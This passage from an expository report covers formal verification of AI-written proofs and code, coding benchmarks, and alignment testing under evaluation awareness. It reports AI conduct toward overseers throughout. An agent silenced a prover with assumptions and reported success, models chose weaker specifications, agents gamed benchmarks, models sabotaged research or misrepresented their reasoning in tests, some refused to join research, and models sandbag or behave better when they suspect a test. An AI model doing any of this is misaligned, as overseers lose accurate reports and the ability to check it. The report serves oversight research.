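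However, a skeptic with a large enough computer can download the exported proof and run a checker on it instead of taking the word of Alpöge or the Lean community. The skeptic still has to trust the checker, the hardware and a reading of the few lines that state the theorem, but can repeat the check with other programs and on other machines. De Toffoli and Duede also accept that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. A draft proof posted on the day of Alpöge's release shows how much such mistakes can matter. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft, a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

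The case for understanding is stronger when it concerns a proof's usefulness. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), seven experts on formal proof, argue that a formalization is not worth much if nobody uses it. Their examples include the 13 million lines in which Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians were already sure the theorem was true, so the code settled no doubt, and the group thinks it probably has little lasting value. Buzzard is continuing to formalize a more modern proof. For the Navier–Stokes result, by contrast, the group says the Lean check played a key role because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible.

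Understanding a proof can also help people trust a theorem when its statement is long. A mathematician who knew how the classification proof handled each sporadic group would probably notice if one of the definitions was too broad. The software can't detect this error, because a proof of a weaker theorem is still valid. For the Riemann hypothesis, people could read the whole statement in a few minutes and compare it with one they had known for decades, so they could trust the theorem before anyone explained the proof.

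Two days after the release, Rubinstein posted the second draft of a guide that covers the argument only for the zeta function, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for this kind of explanatory work, which he calls "proof digestion".

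## Security software written by AI agents and proved in SPARK

Mathematicians could check the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis against one they had known for decades, but most programs have no specification until someone writes one. When an AI agent writes a program, it often writes the specification too. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a large trial in which AI agents wrote encryption software, network protocols and a chat program, together with the specifications and proofs.

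### Proving a short program

The following function divides a by b using only subtraction:

1. Set q to 0 and r to a.
2. While r ≥ b, subtract b from r and add 1 to q.
3. Return q and r.

For 17 and 5, it returns 3 with remainder 2. Its specification has two parts. The precondition is what the caller must guarantee, here a ≥ 0 and b > 0. The postcondition is what the function must then deliver:

a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b.

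The loop may run any number of times, so a tool can't follow every pass. The author of the proof instead supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. Here it is a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0. From the code and these annotations, the tool derives proof obligations, which are formulas that must hold for all values of the variables:

- **Start:** a = 0·b + a and a ≥ 0.
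- **Each pass:** if a = q·b + r and r ≥ b, then a = (q + 1)·b + (r − b) and r − b ≥ 0.
- **End:** if the invariant holds and r < b, the postcondition holds.
- **Termination:** each pass lowers r by at least 1, and r never drops below 0.
- **Overflow:** q + 1 is never too large for the computer to store. This holds because (q + 1)·b is at most a.

If a solver proves all five, the function is correct for every permitted input. With 64-bit numbers there are about 2^126 pairs of inputs, far too many to test.

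Nobody has to trust the invariant, because a bad one makes some obligation fail. If an AI system offered only "r ≥ 0", for example, the tool could not prove the third obligation. Errors in the precondition and postcondition, however, can go undetected. Without "r < b" in the postcondition, a function that always returned q = 0 and r = a would pass, even though it would give 0 with remainder 17 for 17 divided by 5. The sorting specification that an empty list satisfies has the same kind of gap. A precondition can also be too strong. If it required b to be both positive and negative, no input would satisfy it, and the tool would accept any function.

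### What the agents built

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada designed for this kind of analysis. Its tool, GNATprove, derives the obligations and passes them to several SMT solvers. GNATprove can establish results of three strengths. The weakest is that the program never uses a variable before setting it. The next is that the program has no run-time errors, including overflow and access outside an array's bounds. The strongest is functional correctness, meaning that the program computes what its specification requires.

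In Philipp's July 2026 study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the first part of the work and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the rest. The switch was mainly to save money and didn't noticeably change the quality. A human supervisor chose among the agents' proposals and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs for the agents. The agents repeatedly wrote tests, specifications, code and invariants, ran GNATprove, and used its error messages to make repairs.

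GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations:

| Software | What GNATprove established | Lines of code | Obligations |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cryptographic library | Functional correctness for hash functions, AES and X25519; no run-time errors in the rest | 33,100 | 34,820 |
| IKEv2, for private networks | No run-time errors | 6,700 | 2,039 |
| TLS 1.3 and Matrix chat client | No run-time errors | 15,000 | 3,496 |
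| Certificate authority | Correct parsing; no run-time errors in the signature code | 17,300 | 2,696 |
| SSH, for remote login | No run-time errors | 3,800 | 1,190 |
| Hash map, written by a person | Functional correctness | 1,800 | 5,039 |

An attacker who finds a missing bounds check can often read or overwrite memory by sending an overlong message, so proving the absence of run-time errors is valuable in security software. But that proof doesn't show that the SSH program follows the SSH standard, or that the chat client keeps messages secret. The agents proved functional correctness only where the mathematics was simple enough to model, as in AES, a standard cipher, and X25519, a method for agreeing on a secret key. They didn't prove it for any of the post-quantum schemes, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

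The solvers could not prove a few of the obligations, including one about rearranging an 8 × 8 grid of bits in AES. The agents wrote proofs of these in Isabelle.

The SSH prototype and two post-quantum schemes, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. FrodoKEM alone took about six hours of supervision, while a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, but calls this single comparison illustrative only.

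### Bugs that passed every proof

The agents' work went through four automatic checks, which Philipp ranks from strongest to weakest:

1. Proofs cover every input, but only the properties someone has specified.
2. Known-answer tests compare the program's output, byte for byte, with examples published alongside the standards.
3. Interoperability tests connect the program to independently written ones, such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH.
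4. Timing tests look for signs that the running time depends on secret data.

A person also reviewed the specifications. Proof ruled out whole classes of bugs, such as overflows and out-of-bounds access, but it missed at least two serious mistakes.

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes. The agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. GNATprove proved every obligation, and the smallest size passed its known-answer tests. Only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

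The other mistake was in SSH. Both ends of a connection compute their encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order. The standard requires

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id),

where ‖ means "followed by". The agent swapped H and X. The opening handshake still worked because it depends only on H, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH. No obligation covered the order of the items, because no specification mentioned it. Two copies of the agent's own program would have communicated perfectly, since both would have made the same swap.

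Tests found both bugs because the bugs affected ordinary use. An adversary would choose a rarer trigger, such as a single message out of 2^64. In the hash functions, the proof of functional correctness excludes such a trigger, provided the model is right. In ML-KEM, a function that returned a wrong answer for one secret input could still be free of run-time errors and pass every published test. The phrase "formally verified" therefore describes very different protection in different parts of the same library.

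### Silencing the prover

SPARK lets a programmer write `pragma Assume` to make GNATprove accept a statement without proof. In the first attempt at ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it assumed them and reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agents' instructions. The agents then used another setting, `SPARK_Mode => Off`, to exclude code from analysis in many places.

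GNATprove's result was valid given the assumption, but anyone who read only the final "all proved" would have been misled. A simple search can list every assumption and exclusion, because both have to appear in the source code, but deciding which are legitimate is harder. Code that handles network connections has to stay outside SPARK, so Philipp could not ban exclusions altogether. He relies instead on the written rule and human review, which are weaker than the prover against an adversarial agent.

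### Timing, hardware and unproved code

Suppose a function compares a 16-byte secret code with a user's guess and stops at the first byte that differs. It always returns the right answer, so it satisfies the postcondition "return true exactly when the codes are equal". But a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure this difference can find the bytes one at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses if the measurements are free of noise, instead of up to 256^16. A safer version always compares all 16 bytes. Both versions satisfy the same postcondition, so a proof of functional correctness doesn't rule out the unsafe one.

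This is a side channel, a way for information to leak other than through the program's output. Philipp used two timing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, as a pass-or-fail check on several of the cryptographic functions. These checks are sampled tests, not proofs.

The proofs also don't cover other parts of the system. GNATprove checks that the SPARK code calls the random number source correctly, but assumes that the source itself works. If the source returned predictable numbers, attackers could guess the keys even though every proof would remain valid. The compiler, GCC, is also unverified.

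The developers of seL4 have dealt with these limits for longer. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that isolates all other programs from one another. On July 29, 2009, the team finished proving that seL4's C code meets its specification. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code.

The proof described by Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. The team later removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by using tools to prove that the machine code matches the C code. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of boot code. The proofs also assume that devices with direct access to memory,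 such as many network cards, do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak does not cover leaks through timing.

Reviewers can use a short list like this to decide where to look. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, seL4 version 17.0.0, released in the second half of 2026, fixes problems in unverified configurations and follows an audit of code that the proofs do not cover. Some of the changes affect security, and Anthropic had reported a number of the issues.

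The boundary is not always this clear. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries known for their proofs. Nine were in unproved code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, such as a wrong constant in ML-KEM. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, quotes the libraries' developers as replying in February that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Kobeissi's later count includes mistakes in specifications, which a proof takes as given.

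The model used in the proof can also fail to match the source code. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) shows that insecure code can compile, pass its tests and go through a verification tool's translation without a warning.

### How often models can prove their code

Until recently, models wrote code far better than they proved it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus, like GNATprove, leave most of the reasoning to a solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of the proof.

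*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) presents 1,006 competitive programming problems in Rust with Verus specifications. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description 97.5% of the time. Given the right code and specification, it found a proof on the first attempt only 13.8% of the time. It produced the specification, code and proof from the description for 6.8% of the problems.

By October, the proofs were no longer an obstacle on this benchmark. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned the benchmark's problems into 1,325 Lean theorems in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours for $1,792. The model could submit each proof up to 40 times and test drafts freely, so the result is not comparable with GPT-5.5's single attempts. In Verus, Claude also proved 18 of the 50 problems with the longest reference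 proofs on the first attempt, and 49 within ten. The Verus reference proofs were already public and may have helped, but no Lean proofs of the 1,325 theorems existed.

These programs are small, with a median length of 33 lines. The team says it does not yet know how well the method will work on customers' code, where the specifications have to be written from scratch.

### Keeping specifications from becoming trivial

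A model can cheat on a proof benchmark by changing what it was asked to prove. Serbanuta and colleagues require the theorem and the translated program to stay byte-for-byte identical, allow only Lean's three standard axioms, and recheck every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project. Xie and colleagues run Verus with `--no-cheating`, which disables the features that let it accept claims without proof. Bursuc and colleagues also reject proofs that assume a falsehood, and stop models from replacing a postcondition with "true".

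None of these measures helps if the specification was weak from the start. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

Xie and colleagues looked for weak specifications by making faulty versions of each program, collecting their outputs, and checking whether the postcondition rejected them. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The original postcondition also accepted the positions −9 and −8. The team repaired it, but this method is itself a sampled test and can miss other gaps.

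Restating a specification in another language creates another chance to weaken it. Serbanuta and colleagues validated 658 of their 1,007 restated specifications with the benchmark's tests. Agents reviewed most of the rest and found no errors, but in two groups totaling 178 specifications, they reviewed only a sample of 40. The larger group had 134 specifications, and more than a dozen of them could be weakened even though the 20 reviewed were clean.

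Specifications written by people can also be wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a Lean benchmark with 161 human-written specifications. The agents judged 80 of them wrong, and its creators accepted every finding. Many of the 80 were too strict or contradictory for any correct program to satisfy. But agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proved that programs met 34 of the faulty specifications, and succeeded more often when the mistake made the specification weaker.

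CLEVER also requires a proof that a model's specification is equivalent to the reference. Writing P and Q for the two specifications, the model must prove that

for every program f, f satisfies P on all inputs if and only if f satisfies Q on all inputs.

If no program can satisfy specification P or specification Q, then "f satisfies P" and "f satisfies Q" are both false for every program f, so the two specifications count as equivalent even if they have nothing in common. Sosso and colleagues found two such empty proofs, and suggest comparing P and Q on each input separately, or requiring a working program for each specification.

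### When the AI writes the specification

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on writing code that meets their own specifications, using 400 problems across C, Java, Rust and Python. The model reads a plain description, writes a specification, and then writes code that a verifier checks against it. Separately, a program compares the specification with human-written requirements that the model never saw. The model's precondition must accept every input that the requirements allow, and its postcondition must imply everything required of the code.

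Across four models, 71.0% of the first attempts passed the verifier, but only 44.1% both passed and covered all the requirements. Claude Sonnet 5 did best. With the team's method for drafting specifications and repairing code, it got these results on 100 problems in each language:

| Language | Passed the verifier | Also covered every requirement |
|---|---:|---:|
| C | 77 | 31 |
| Java | 97 | 73 |
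| Rust | 97 | 73 |
| Python | 90 | 85 |

In C, more than half of the programs that passed had an inadequate specification. C specifications have to cover details that are easy to forget, such as which parts of memory a function may change. If a postcondition covers only the return value, a function can satisfy it and still overwrite another program's data.

Repeated feedback from the verifier widened the gap. When another model, DeepSeek V3.2, could repair its C programs, the number that passed rose from 34 to 60, but the number that also covered every requirement rose only from 8 to 11, because the repairs could not add requirements that the specification had left out.

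A model may also choose a weaker specification because it is easier to prove. In a small study of ten Python functions, Danial and Khan (2026) observed in *TrustedCode* that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, fell back on the simplest specification when it could not prove a complex one. The loop rewarded only a successful proof, so the model needed no bad intent to do this.

Reviewing the specification is a defense that saves effort only if the specification is easier to read than the code. For the division function, one line of specification describes what the loop does. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program 33, so reading only the specification saves a reviewer little. The reviewer also has to notice what the specification leaves out, which is harder than spotting a wrong line.

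Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their written standards. The swapped items in SSH would then have made the proof fail, and the agent could not have carried its own misreading into the specification. Another proposal is to have independent agents derive programs and tests from the same standard, so that a mistake by one shows up as a disagreement. Like a second proof checker, this protects better against accidents than against an adversary.

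Both ideas need a standard to start from, and much of what people want from a program has none. The agents in the SPARK study also built a graphical interface for the chat client, and GNATprove proved parts of it free of run-time errors. No proof obligation covers whether the interface runs smoothly and looks acceptable, so people had to judge that by using it.

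## Coding benchmarks that score by test suites

Few programs come with proofs like those the SPARK agents wrote. Developers usually measure how well an AI model can program by giving it tasks and running tests on the result. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, from 2023, which takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. For each task, the model gets the text of an issue (a bug report or request) that the project's programmers have since resolved, along with the code as it stood before the fix.

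The model can change the code in any way. The benchmark then runs two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the model has resolved the issue. The second set passes on the old code, so a failure means the change has broken something else. The task counts as solved if every test passes, without anyone having to read the code or explain why it works.

### One wrong input out of 2^64

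Suppose that a function takes a 64-bit number, which can have 2^64 values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. The function is right for all of them except one. If a tester tries 3,000 different random inputs, the chance of finding the bad one is

3,000 / 2^64 ≈ 1.6 × 10^−16,

or about 1.6 in 10^16. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try every input.

An accidental error this rare may never matter. If people call the function a billion times a day on random inputs, they will hit the bad one about once in 50 million years. But if the function checks access codes, the error might be that it wrongly accepts one particular code. Someone who planted that error knows the code and has to send it only once. The 3/n rule holds only for random inputs, and an attacker's input isn't random. If an AI system writes code for a public website, anyone can supply the input.

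Accidental bugs can also occur on inputs that no test covers. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, gives the example of binary search in Java's standard library, which found the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. In a list of more than about a billion items, the sum could be too large to store as an ordinary integer. The bug remained for nearly a decade because no test used a list that long.

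### The audits of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of progress. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9% and rising slowly, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the issue did not specify. For example, one task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.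 In 26 others, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One of these tasks described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

Faults like these make a benchmark reject good work, which does not help an adversary. The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks and their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project being tested, had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

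To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three reproduced details of some tasks or solutions from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a comment from one human fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

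Scores kept rising anyway. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 first on September 1, 2026, with 97%. If that run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty. Some of those were difficult but not impossible, and a model might guess what a maintainer would do. But memorization probably contributed to a score this high.

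The research group Epoch AI once estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%. Even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would put the rate at 16% of the 500. In an earlier review for the group, Brand and Denain called SWE-bench Verified one of the best public tests of coding agents but rated its contamination risk as high. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The label is part of a series of benchmark audits that Stewart (2026) announced in October in *The Epoch Brief*.

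OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice later in 2026, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and judged 200 broken. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249.

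Some of these faults would help an adversary, because the tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. This was the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. Both figures exclude any weak tests that the filter missed.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard come with an audit trail containing audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of the tasks.

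### Passing without doing the task

A model can pass by remembering a solution or looking it up instead of working it out. The human fix may be in the project's stored history, and it is usually on the internet too. Epoch AI therefore deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar changes, which hide the history and block GitHub.

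Measures like these remove a known shortcut, but models find others. In October 2026, Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra had found "a creative way to break" a board-game benchmark that Epoch AI runs. In the SAT project described earlier, AI agents tried having a solver stop early and guess the answer.

Amrollahi and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models to pass tests. This training rewards correct and incorrect programs equally if they give the right output on the tested inputs, so a model may learn to write either, even without bad intent.

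Stronger tests give some idea of how many wrong programs get through. Amrollahi and colleagues cite three such efforts:

- HumanEval+ added tests to an early benchmark of short functions, and about a third of the solutions that had passed then failed.
- SWE-bench+ examined solutions that had passed SWE-bench and flagged 55.36% of them as suspicious, though a suspicious solution may still be right.
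- UTBoost used a language model to write more tests for SWE-bench. These exposed 92 faulty patches (changes to the code) and showed that leaderboard scores had been 6 to 7 points too high.

These counts are minimums in one respect, because each includes only the errors that its own method could detect.

### What maintainers reject

A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain a project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

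The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged 68% of them. METR, which evaluates AI models, scored models relative to this rate, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

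Some rejections were for poor style or failure to follow the project's conventions. Others were for patches that broke other code or did not resolve the issue, problems the tests had missed. The tests rarely failed a valid patch. When maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rates may be different now. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The experiment also doesn't measure how well maintainers would detect sabotage, since nobody planted any.

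### What FrontierCode grades

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether maintainers would merge a patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria consist of blockers, all of which a patch must satisfy to score above zero, and less important points of quality.

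Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files a patch may change, or use a language model to judge whether the code is readable. If the agent writes its own tests, the benchmark runs them on the original broken code, where they must fail. This catches tests that pass whatever the code does. A test that always fails would also meet this requirement, so the tests also have to be run on the repaired code.

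One task is to write a new function that prints warnings, for use throughout a C++ program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. A test of the output can't detect this, because the printed text is the same either way. But if someone later redirects the function's output to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest to the screen. The maintainer treated this as a blocking issue. A proof that the program prints the right text would also have missed the problem, unless the specification covered how the text gets printed.

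The authors also tested their own grading by each playing a lazy or adversarial programmer and trying to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. Devin looked for further tricks. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro. Attacking the grading is a sensible way to find weak criteria, but like the planted defects in Philipp's verification farm, it covers only the attacks that someone thought of. An adversary could also write code or comments to mislead the language models that grade style.

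Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, describes 43% more blockers, larger changes and more emphasis on thoroughness. For instance, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

Cognition's reviewers found that even merged code was not a reliable standard. Their reference solution differs from the one the project merged in 80% of the tasks, and in one project an auditing agent found a security hole in the merged code.

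When the benchmark launched in June, Cognition planned to keep the tasks private so that models could not train on them. Outsiders therefore can't easily repeat the kind of audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info".

### The argument for requiring proofs

Amrollahi and colleagues think better tests will not be enough. They want coding benchmarks to include tasks with a formal specification, where the model has to submit a program and a proof that the program meets the specification on every input. They argue mainly that any set of tests is finite, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong on other inputs.

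They also appeal to undecidability. No algorithm, and therefore no test suite, can determine for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, whereas a proof only has to show that one particular program stops. This is correct, but it matters less in practice than the first argument. Users care little about a program that would stop after a thousand years, and a test with a time limit rejects such a program on any input it covers.

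To measure how often models could supply proofs, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 the 189 tasks of Verina, a benchmark of small Lean functions. Claude's programs passed the tests on 142 tasks. For each of these, Claude had up to 50 attempts to prove its program correct and, if those failed, another 50 to prove it wrong. It proved 29 correct and none wrong, which left 113 undecided. GPT-5.1 left 101 undecided.

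The team concedes that most of the undecided programs are probably correct. The experiment therefore measured how well two models could write proofs, and found no wrong program that the tests had accepted. The VeriContest results described earlier show that newer models are much better at writing proofs, so requiring proofs is now more practical than it was with these two models.

The team's other evidence comes from six real bugs in SWE-bench projects. One was in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a function that lists derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original. Given the list 1, 0, it accepted 1, 0 as a derangement because both positions differ from the sorted list 0, 1. The project's tests had missed this. A short Lean specification rules out the bug by requiring an accepted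 candidate to differ from the original in every position.

The six specifications have a median length of 28 lines, so they took fairly little effort to write. But the team chose them from about twenty attempts, and wrote them after the bugs were known. The specification for derangements also covers only the property that the bug violated, so a function that rejected every candidate would satisfy it. These cases are good evidence that a specification can express what the tests missed, but weaker evidence that someone would have written the right specification before knowing about the bug.

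### Cost, and cheaper ways to find bugs

The most practical objection is that writing specifications takes a lot of work. Amrollahi and colleagues reply that a benchmark can reuse each specification for every model. They think people could already write 100 by hand for SWE-bench tasks. About half of the original 2,294 tasks involve mathematical Python libraries, where Lean's library offers the most help. Code that spans many files, stores data between runs or does several things at once remains an open problem. Reuse saves much less work outside a benchmark, where most programs need their own specification.

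Another objection is that models could learn to game proofs as they have gamed tests. The team answers that this would require either a bug in Lean's kernel, which it considers rare, or a specification that fails to capture what people want. It treats only the second as a real threat, but kernel bugs deserve more attention, given the false Collatz disproof and the kernel bugs found in the search that followed.

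A third reply is that programmers can find many real bugs without proofs. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs, exposed the SAT solver errors and the memory error in Lean's runtime described earlier. In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that every output must obey, and a tool checks it on generated inputs.

The derangement bug shows how well this can work. No item in the output may be in its original place. A random ordering of five different numbers generated by the tool is already sorted only once in 120 times. For every other ordering, the faulty function lists at least one rearrangement that breaks the rule, so the first random list would expose the bug more than 99% of the time. The programmer needs no proof, and the tool runs the actual Python code, whereas the Lean proof concerns a model of that code that someone has to write and check.

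Amrollahi and colleagues agree that programmers should use such methods, but note that random generation has the same limit as other sampling. An adversary could write a function that lists derangements correctly except when given one chosen ordering of 20 numbers. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, so random lists would almost certainly miss the bad one. If the same one-line rule were used as a specification, any attempt to prove the function correct would fail.

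## Alignment tests on models that suspect a test

Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test. The software ran the exhaust controls at full strength during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable equipment while driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the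 pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, these cars could emit up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted this and said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

More laboratory tests would not have exposed the cars, because each test would have triggered the same software. The road measurements worked because the software treated them as ordinary driving.

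### Why a test has to look like real use

A sample is useful only if the system under test can't tell it from real use. Suppose that a system misbehaves on a fraction p_test of test inputs and a fraction p_use of real ones. Suppose also that the system tries to label each input "real" or "test". It will label some real inputs "real", and some test inputs too. Let δ be the largest gap between those two rates that the system could achieve. Then

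p_use ≤ p_test + δ.

The proof uses a method that labels an input "real" whenever the system misbehaves on it. The gap for this method is p_use − p_test. The system can carry out the method, so the gap is at most δ.

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests without a failure put p_test below about 0.1%. But if δ is 10%, the bound for real use is about 10.1%, and more tests cannot bring it below 10%. For Volkswagen's software, δ was close to 100%.

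The bound depends on the gap between how often the system suspects a test during tests and during ordinary work, not on how often it suspects one overall. If a model suspected a test in 96% of tests and in 95% of its ordinary work, its suspicions would hardly help it tell the two apart. A model can also recognize a test and behave no differently. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and notes that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models encourages it.

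### How an alignment evaluation works

A model is aligned if it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people have set for it. This is roughly the definition in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models. To evaluate alignment, testers give a model a task, some tools and an opportunity to do something its developer would not want. They then score the transcript, which records what the model wrote and did.

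*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research, and a refusal doesn't show how the model would have done the work.

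In later tests, UK AISI also measured how often models continued sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Opus 4.6, and its outputs were more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. The institute cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might have suspected they were being tested.

Developers run many such tests. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, describes an audit of 2,300 sessions scored on about 30 measures. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which was released in September, also covers the training data, the model's use inside the company and an analysis of its internal workings. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on misaligned behavior overall,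 but better than Mythos 5.

Passing an alignment test is evidence that a model chose not to misbehave only if the model noticed the chance to misbehave and took the situation to be real. Developers use the result as one premise in a longer argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. Its reasons are the alignment assessment, the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the way it trained these models. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

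### What Mythos 5.2 did in its tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes two ways it can distort results. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities (sandbagging), or it may act more safely and cooperatively than it otherwise would.

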